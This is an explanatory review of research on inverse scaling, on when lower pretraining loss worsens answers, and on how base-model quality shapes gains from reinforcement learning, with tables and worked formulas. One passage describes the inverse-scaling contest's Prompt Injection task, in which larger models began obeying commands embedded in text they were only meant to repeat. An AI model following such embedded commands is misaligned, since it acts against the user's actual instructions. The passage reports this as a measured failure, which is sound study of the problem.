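Lower loss can also worsen answers more directly, because the model gets better at imitating people's mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest GPT-3 model answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

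The paper distinguishes this kind of error from ordinary ignorance. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the correct answer is 152,643. Better prediction of text should make that mistake rarer, because people don't usually write the wrong product, but it should make the superstition more common if that is what people usually write.

Suppose that 60% of writers continue a sentence about a broken mirror with bad luck and 40% with broken glass. A perfect predictor gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its loss on that choice is

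$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4=0.67\text{ nats}$$

Suppose that, in the training text, a question is followed by a superstition 60% of the time and by the truth 40% of the time. A model that predicts these probabilities exactly has a loss of 0.67 nats, the lowest possible. A model that gives the superstition a probability of 0.1 and the truth 0.9 has a loss of 1.42 nats, more than twice as much. Pretraining would push the second model toward the first. If a user always takes the most likely continuation, the first model gives the superstition every time.

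The best model in the study was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It gave true answers to 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

Two features of the test make this decline look worse than it is. To write 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues tried drafts on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which lowers that model's score. They also scored "No comment" and true but irrelevant answers as truthful, which raises the scores of small models that give useless answers. However, larger models also did worse in other model families and when they only had to choose among written answers. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions worded the same way, so the phrasing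 did not cause the decline.

### When the decline reverses

The contest's largest models used about 5.6 × 10²³ operations of training compute. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same eleven tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as the contest's largest models. As model size increased, scores on six tasks fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Scores on four tasks still fell steadily, and scores on one rose throughout.

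Wei and colleagues suggest that the six tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the real task. We can put this into a formula for questions with two options. Let *t* be the share of questions on which the model does the real task, and *d* the share of the remaining questions on which it falls for the distractor. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

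$$\text{accuracy}=t+\frac{(1-t)(1-d)}{2}$$

| Invented model | Does the real task (*t*) | Falls for the distractor otherwise (*d*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 80% | 19% |
| Large | 80% | 95% | 80.5% |

The medium model scores far below the small one even though it is the first to show any ability at the real task, so scores can fall while that ability improves. Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it by measuring how well the models performed the distractor tasks alone.

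"U-shaped" also describes some tasks on which performance recovered only slightly. McKenzie and colleagues object to the label for Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, because the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. The largest PaLM also scored below the smallest on Modus Tollens. Of the six tasks, only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect showed a strong recovery.

Later models have done much better on several of the tasks. McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4's results on five tasks and took its Hindsight Neglect score from OpenAI. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before answering.

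| Task | PaLM, as size grew | GPT-4 | The three models tested in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then rose | 100% | Near-perfect for most |
| Modus Tollens | Fell, then partly recovered | Near-perfect | Above 98% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Rose | Near-perfect | Near-perfect for most |
| Into the Unknown | Fell | Good | Unaffected by longer reasoning |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Fell | Mixed | Claude Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning |
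| Memo Trap | Fell, then partly recovered | Below chance | o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning; Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without |
| Resisting Correction | Fell, then partly recovered | Not tested | Improved with longer reasoning |
| NeQA | Fell, then partly recovered | Not tested | Unaffected by longer reasoning |
| Redefine | Fell | Not tested | Stable, or improved with longer reasoning |
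| Sig Figs | Fell, then rose | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prompt Injection | Fell | Not tested | Not tested |

The decline was most persistent on Memo Trap, where GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model despite being much more capable in general. The 2025 results show that good models can now do several of these tasks, but the results don't extend the old curves, because Gema and colleagues varied how long the models reasoned, not their size, and all three models had gone through extensive post-training.

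Models can also improve at a task and then get worse. In Prompt Injection, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Loss on the correct output fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, as models learned to copy the pattern, then rose as models became able to follow the commands they were supposed to ignore. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models would have expected further improvement.

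### Getting worse during one training run

Models of different sizes can differ in other ways, so it helps to track a single model as it trains. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) followed eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens of training. It tested them on the ten multiple-choice tasks from the contest and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA.

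The largest model got worse on eight of the twelve tests at some point in its training. On five of them (both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression), larger models' scores fell more during training. On Resisting Correction, where a model must copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes, the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best until its score dropped fairly suddenly late in training. None of the smaller models showed that drop.

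Loss on some single tokens also rises during training, but here whole tasks get worse. There was only one run of each size, so a drop in one model could be peculiar to that run. The tests were also ones on which larger models already did worse, so we can't infer from these results how many ordinary skills decline during training.

### More parameters, less reasoning

Lower loss can also bring worse answers on ordinary school mathematics, not just on trick tasks like the contest's. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports this for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can therefore add experts, and so parameters, without increasing the computation per token.

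Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. When they added experts and kept the number used per token fixed, the loss on both training and held-out text kept falling. They then measured the loss on the correct answers to four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Effect of adding experts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | Loss on the answers kept falling |
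| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Loss on the answers kept falling |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Loss on the answers fell, then rose |
| GSM-Plus (a harder variant of GSM8K) | Loss on the answers fell, then rose |

Accuracy on GSM8K also stopped improving and in some cases fell. A separate set of models, trained mainly on Python code, showed a similar pattern in programming. Among those that used many parameters per token, the models with the most experts had lower pretraining loss but solved fewer problems on the first attempt.

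The proposed explanation is a shortage of data. Extra experts give a model more room to store facts, but each expert is then trained on fewer tokens. Mathematics scores were best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all experts. With 125 billion tokens, the best size is therefore about 6 billion parameters, and doubling it would leave about 10 tokens per parameter. Average loss can keep falling in the larger model if better recall of facts lowers it more than worse reasoning raises it.

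Nakamura and colleagues tried to recover the lost skill by training the models on GSM8K with RL and, separately, by sampling 128 answers to each problem and taking the most common one. Both methods raised scores, but the models with the lowest pretraining loss still did worse than some with higher loss. The result may depend on the amount of text, since the best number of experts could be higher with more of it.

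*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) also reports a best model size for reasoning, in models trained on artificial networks of facts about invented entities. The best size grew with the number of facts and the number of kinds of relation between entities. This is weaker evidence that size does harm, because the best size may only be the point where adding parameters stops helping.

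### More training, worse fine-tuning

Training for longer can cause a different problem, which appears only after developers modify the model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Its scores were roughly level with those of a checkpoint trained on half as much text.

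To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Suppose a model's perplexity falls from 20 to 18 to 17 as training continues, and the same noise raises those values by 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Perplexity is then 21, 20 and 21, so the longest-trained model is no better than the first. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Smaller changes to the parameters did less damage, but they also limited how much the model could learn from fine-tuning.

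It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the ratio DeepMind recommended. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the decline depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, that model would need about 21 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Their OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run in which the learning rate was changing, though their smaller experiments removed that complication.

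### Long answers that lead large models astray

Sometimes a larger model gives worse answers because the prompt fails to bring out a skill it has. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five ordinary benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters were right more often on average than the largest ones. The share ranged from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU to 11.3% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

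Hakim suspected that large models were talking themselves into mistakes. To test this, he gave seven models the same 115 problems and asked for short answers, of under 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading comprehension:

| | Usual prompt | Request for a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four larger models | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Three smaller models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Smaller models' lead | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

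With brief answers, the smaller models' 13.1-point lead on GSM8K became a 7.7-point lead for the larger models, and the lead reversed similarly on the MMLU questions. Brevity made no real difference on BoolQ. Hakim thinks this is because BoolQ questions require a model to combine several sentences of the passage, so the extra words are useful.

The experiment probably overstates the effect. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed them, so almost any change of prompt had more room to raise those models' scores than to lower them. A fairer test would also try short answers on problems the large models usually get right. Hakim acknowledges that he picked the four larger models partly for their tendency to overthink. Two of them, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were also smaller than the study's cut-off for a large model.

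Hakim proposes that the answers are long because human raters reward thoroughness during post-training. If so, lower pretraining loss doesn't cause the long answers, and a developer could correct them without changing the base model.

Reasoning models can similarly give worse answers when they reason for longer. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two pieces of fruit after reading irrelevant sentences about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse at this task with longer reasoning, but it was stable on standard arithmetic tests.

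### Telling the explanations apart

Imitation, distractors and poor prompting can all make a larger model score lower, but they imply different things about what the model learned as its loss fell.

| Explanation | Effect of lower loss | Evidence that would support it | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of flawed text | Makes a common human mistake more likely | Errors match popular ones and become more frequent in better base models | TruthfulQA |
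| A distractor learned before the real task | Teaches a misleading shortcut first | With the same prompt, scores fall below chance and later recover | Hindsight Neglect |
| Poor elicitation | May improve the skill without improving the answer | The same model succeeds when only the prompt changes | Hakim's GSM8K problems |

More pretraining may eventually fix errors caused by a distractor, but it can worsen errors that come from imitating web text. Lin and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning models toward a goal other than imitation. They also found that changing the prompt had a large effect on how often the biggest GPT-3 model avoided falsehoods, but not on how often its answers were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthful answers seems to have made the model more cautious without drawing out much hidden knowledge.

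Several tasks fit more than one explanation. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, three of the four tasks on which PaLM's performance had still been getting worse with size became U-shaped, and the fourth became flat. When the example also included written reasoning, scores on NeQA and three of those four tasks rose with model size. A distractor may have misled the models, but the larger ones could avoid it with very little help. Scores on Modus Tollens were almost 100% at every size, but this is hard to interpret because a solved example that ends in "Yes" may give away the answer to every question.

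Instruction-tuning does not always help. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on the Resisting Correction task declined more steeply in models fine-tuned to be helpful or to follow instructions than in base models.

The mixture-of-experts and overtraining results need other explanations. Nakamura and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting correct mathematical answers, so neither a misleading prompt nor a long-winded reply can be the whole cause. In Springer's experiments, the base model lost skill only during fine-tuning.

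### How common reversals are

A contest to find failures can prove that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. Entrants designed tasks to make large models fail, and nobody counted the ideas they tried and dropped. Hakim cites a less selective sample, BIG-Bench, in which 12 of 204 tasks showed inverse scaling, but BIG-Bench also included many unusual tasks.

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) counted more systematically how often smaller models beat larger ones. They compared vision-language models, which answer questions about images, within four families on the categories of eight standard benchmarks. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of 10,434 comparisons. In 375 comparisons (3.6%), the category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model got at least five more of them right.

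Some of those gaps were large. On puzzles that ask which piece completes a picture, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%, though the larger was a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Other gaps may be due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant on a standard test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

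When Saxena and colleagues asked both models in each pair to reason step by step, 96 of the 375 cases remained. The drop came partly from smaller models doing worse, so better elicitation of the larger models explains only some of it. Reversals were also rarer between models of very different sizes. In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model beat the largest by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons.

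These rates depend on what counts as a smaller model doing better. Hakim counted any problem on which small models had a higher average, while Saxena and colleagues required a lead of five questions across a category. Both compared released models that differ in training data and post-training as well as size, and neither measured pretraining loss. Their figures are therefore more useful for choosing between products than for estimating how often lower loss makes a model worse.

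## Lower loss as a starting point for reinforcement learning

Developers now put base models through long runs of RL, so the value of pretraining depends partly on how much RL can then improve the model. In the kind of RL they use for mathematics and code, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. If no attempt succeeds, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

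### How often the base model needs to succeed

GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm pushes the model toward attempts that score above the group's average and away from those that score below it. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that group.

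If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Groups needed, on average, to get one with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 1.2 |

A very small fall in loss can raise the success rate tenfold. A model becomes ten times as likely to write a particular 1,000-token solution if its loss on that solution falls by ln(10)/1,000, or about 0.0023 nats per token. Most problems have many correct solutions, so this is only a rough guide, but a difference in loss too small to see on a chart could determine whether RL makes any progress.

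Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, counted how many successful groups RL needs. They trained small models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They varied how often the pretraining games showed a player switching to the hammer after the key failed, then trained the models with RL.

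Most runs learned to switch tools on all nine types of obstacle or on none. A run had a 50% chance of learning when the expected number of groups containing an attempt that switched tools and won was about 35. The chance was 10% when the expected number was 10, and 90% when it was 80. At the success rates in the table, reaching an expected 35 such groups would take about 2,200, 240 and 43 groups of 16 attempts, respectively. The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe and comes from models with at most 85 million parameters, so it may not apply to large language models.

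When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games, none of 90 runs learned it. RL made the switch even rarer, because the key kept earning rewards. With four or eight times as much RL at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Much more RL can therefore compensate for a weaker base model.

Larger models can run into the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes using RL to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs, although the training run was stable. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods failed on a task the base model never solved, but all four worked when the base model began with a success rate of about 20%.

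### Chess models from pretraining to RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how pretraining affects the results of RL. They chose chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. Their models went through three stages:

1. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the moves in up to 52 billion tokens of human games.
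2. In fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations of a chess puzzle before choosing one. This reasoning consisted entirely of chess moves, with no words.
3. In RL, they solved puzzles that each had one correct line of play. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

Because RL is expensive, the researchers used only four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) for their main RL runs, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They measured pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in a single attempt, and found that it followed this law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

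$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

*R* is the score after RL, *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens and *C*_RL is the RL compute. The reference level *C*_ref is 10²⁰ operations. The two functions are

$$f(L)=0.031+129.85\,e^{-12.85L},\qquad g(N,T)=a+b\log_{10}T+c\log_{10}N$$

The first function gives the score at the reference level of RL compute, and the second gives the points gained for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If pretraining lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.50, the predicted score at the reference level rises from 14% to 24%. A rougher fit to the scores before RL gives 6% and 10% at the same two losses, so RL widens the gap between the models from 4 points to 10.

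More pretraining tokens also made RL improve the score faster. Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. In those fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The law predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 1.0 point when the researchers supplied the measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss too. On four more runs left out of the fit, at two other sizes (32 and 410 million parameters), the errors were 1.7 and 2.3 points. When they left all the 680-million-parameter runs out of the fit, the error for those runs rose to 4.8 points. Predictions for still larger models could be further off.

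The rank correlation between lower loss and a higher score rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL compute to 0.99 at 10²⁰. The 0.99 figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends partly on extrapolated scores. Given the reported batch sizes and answer lengths, even the longest run of a 20-million-parameter model could have used only about 10¹⁹ operations.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

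With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for it. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute that went to RL in the best runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. In the fitted law, the best share also rises with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Many splits near the best one give almost the same score, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

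Pretraining comes first because RL achieves little when it starts from a weak model. As the compute budget grows, additional pretraining lowers the loss by less and RL becomes a better use of additional compute, though this shift may not continue at every scale. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, fine-tuning and RL in which the best share of compute for RL does not always rise with the total budget. In this model, that share is larger when the fine-tuning examples contain more errors.

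The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the measure of success. Shen and colleagues calculated pass@16, the share of puzzles for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. RL raised pass@16 for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same compute for RL. A developer who can easily check many answers might therefore prefer more pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

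To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. They fine-tuned 14 checkpoints from between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then ran RL on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

This check is encouraging but limited. All the checkpoints came from one training run, so lower loss always came with more training tokens, and the experiment can't separate their effects. No model in chess or mathematics had many more than a billion parameters. The chess models also used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and solving a puzzle requires no knowledge of the world outside the board. The numbers in the law describe these chess models, and the researchers looked for the pattern in only one other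 domain, mathematics.

### Whether RL creates new skill

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, pretraining determines which problems it can ever solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for this view, often called sharpening, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version within 128 attempts.

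RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. In one of Yue's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to answers written by the RL model. Their results cover models with at most 32 billion parameters and the RL methods of early 2025. They left open whether much longer RL would change the outcome.

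Shen and colleagues could examine the question more closely in chess because they could calculate the probability of every legal move. They compared the fine-tuned model with the same model after RL:

| Change during RL | What happened to the correct move | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Already among the model's top three, it became more likely | Easy puzzles |
| Discovery | It rose from a probability below 5% into the top three | Hard puzzles |
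| Reinforced error | It stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely | Hard puzzles |

Pure sharpening would raise all the move probabilities to the same power and rescale them to add up to 1. The best single power accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models, so RL did more than sharpen. On easy puzzles it mostly strengthened existing preferences, and on hard ones it also raised the probability of moves that the model had almost never chosen. RL also reinforced errors, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved.

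However, a model may still find a move with a probability below 5% if it gets enough attempts. A move with a probability of 4% appears in about half of all sets of 16 attempts and in practically every set of 256. Under Yue's measure, that puzzle would count as one the model could already solve. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether turning a rare success into a regular one counts as a new skill. Either way, the change makes the model much more useful to someone who gets only one answer.

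Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that the effect of RL depends on how hard the training problems are. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, pass@128 improved on harder problems, including some with 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never solved. They recommend choosing problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, and updating the selection as the model improves.

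For RL to help in a new setting, pretraining also had to include some examples of it. The models failed to transfer their skills to a new kind of story if it made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, RL could extend what they had learned from very simple examples to the hardest problems. This small amount of relevant text had little effect on the average loss but made a large difference to what the models could learn through RL.

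Partial credit can help when a model never succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model initially wrote no fully correct programs for certain tasks, and RL with all-or-nothing rewards failed. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests each program passed, until the model produced a few complete solutions. They then rewarded only complete solutions, and the model learned to solve nearly all the problems. This is stronger evidence of new skill than the chess result, but the method requires tasks where partial success is easy to score.

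### When average loss misjudges a base model

RL depends on how often a model produces good answers, which average loss measures only indirectly. Suppose each question has one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on nine questions out of ten and one in ten billion on the tenth. Both have an average loss of 2.30 nats per answer. Model B starts out answering 90% of questions correctly, compared with 10% for model A. But RL can't teach model B to answer the tenth question, because it almost never produces the correct answer, whereas model A can improve on every question.

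Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this difference in *The Coverage Principle*. A model has good coverage if it rarely makes a good answer far less likely than it is in the training data. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a program picks the best of many sampled answers. Pretraining tends to improve coverage, which helps explain why loss predicts the results of RL. But in an experiment on a graph puzzle, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's predictions kept improving on average.

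Testing the base model directly may therefore be more useful than measuring its loss. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, ran RL on checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that those with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early checkpoints did not improve.

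On harder mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model started with a higher score than the 1-billion-parameter model but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gains from RL much larger. The choice of pretraining text can therefore affect gains from RL more than model size does. Very long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune.

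Bansal and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning causes the sharpening effect. When they ran RL straight after pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, but when they fine-tuned the model first, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue's mathematics models showed the effect even though they also went straight from pretraining to RL. Bansal's team drew at most 32 answers per problem, while base models in Yue's tests sometimes needed hundreds of answers to overtake the RL-trained models.

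### How much information RL provides

RL also gives a model less information per token than pretraining does, according to Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, every token reveals what the right prediction was, which provides about 3 bits of information late in training. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens to learn at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. If a task takes a million tokens, the model learns at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

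A better base model reduces this disadvantage. A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 at 1%, and 0.01 at 0.1%.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on learning, and that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is useless to most people, while RL teaches whether an attempt succeeded, which is nearly always relevant to the task. He suggests that RL works well despite providing so little information because it teaches narrow skills in depth. If so, models that improve mainly through RL should show fewer unexpected gains in areas their developers did not train them in. He does not test this hypothesis.

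Low efficiency does not by itself mean that returns to RL diminish faster. Suppose a model's score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in compute, and RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same effect:

$$\text{score}=a+b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000}=(a-4b)+b\log_{10}C$$

The curve is lower by 4*b* points, but its slope is still *b*. Ord agreed when a commenter made this point about a related argument of his. The curve flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues, which can happen if the model's attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then gain only half as much from each tenfold increase in compute. Developers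 could avoid some of this loss by limiting the length of attempts, but harder problems often need longer ones.

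## What released frontier models show

Released frontier models are far stronger than the models in the controlled experiments, but it is harder to tell what caused their improvements. Between releases, developers change the training data, the algorithms, the amount of RL and the time a model may spend reasoning all at once, and they seldom publish the loss.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's early models come closest to a clean series. The compute estimates are from Ord's essay for Forethought, and the task lengths are METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate.

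| Model | Training compute (operations) | Increase | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | ×75 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | ×67 | about 5 minutes |

The two increases in compute were almost equal, but the first made the tasks models could complete about 4 times longer and the second about 30 times longer. Scores on fixed tests also rose sharply from GPT-3 to GPT-4, from 43.9% to 86.4% on MMLU and from 0% to 67% on the HumanEval programming exercises.

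GPT-4 had gone through post-training and the original GPT-3 had not, which might explain some of the difference between them. OpenAI checked this on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained version 74.0%, so nearly all of that skill came from pretraining. The check did not cover long tasks, where a model has to follow instructions and use tools.

### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

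GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute and did not reason at length before answering. Its loss on OpenAI's code was 0.876, about 4% below GPT-4's. The corrected DeepMind formula predicts a fall of about 1.5% for web text at that scale. The two percentages are for different kinds of text, but nothing here suggests that the scaling law had failed.

OpenAI compared the model at launch with GPT-4o, whose loss of 0.904 was close to GPT-4's, and with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained by RL to reason before answering:

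| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on all four tests, by a wide margin on three. It also answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini but was much worse at mathematics and programming. These results fit Raschka's view that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training trains a model to use it.

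OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as progress in pretraining and a stronger base for future reasoning models, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned that the model would not top the benchmarks. Ord saw the muted reception as evidence of diminishing returns. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps. He counted GPT-5 among those runs, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published series shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If GPT-5's run was much bigger, the extra compute did not make the model a much better predictor.

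OpenAI has not published scores for GPT-4.5 after the kind of RL that produced its reasoning models. Better base models gained more from RL in the chess experiments, so GPT-4.5's launch scores may understate how much its lower loss helped.

### Two measures of overall ability

Single tests saturate, so comparisons over several years need a broader measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and tests on a common scale. In the version that Ho and colleagues proposed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

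$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50% and one at 170 would score 88%. A fitting program finds the values that best match all known results, so no model has to take every test.

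In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributes it to reasoning models.

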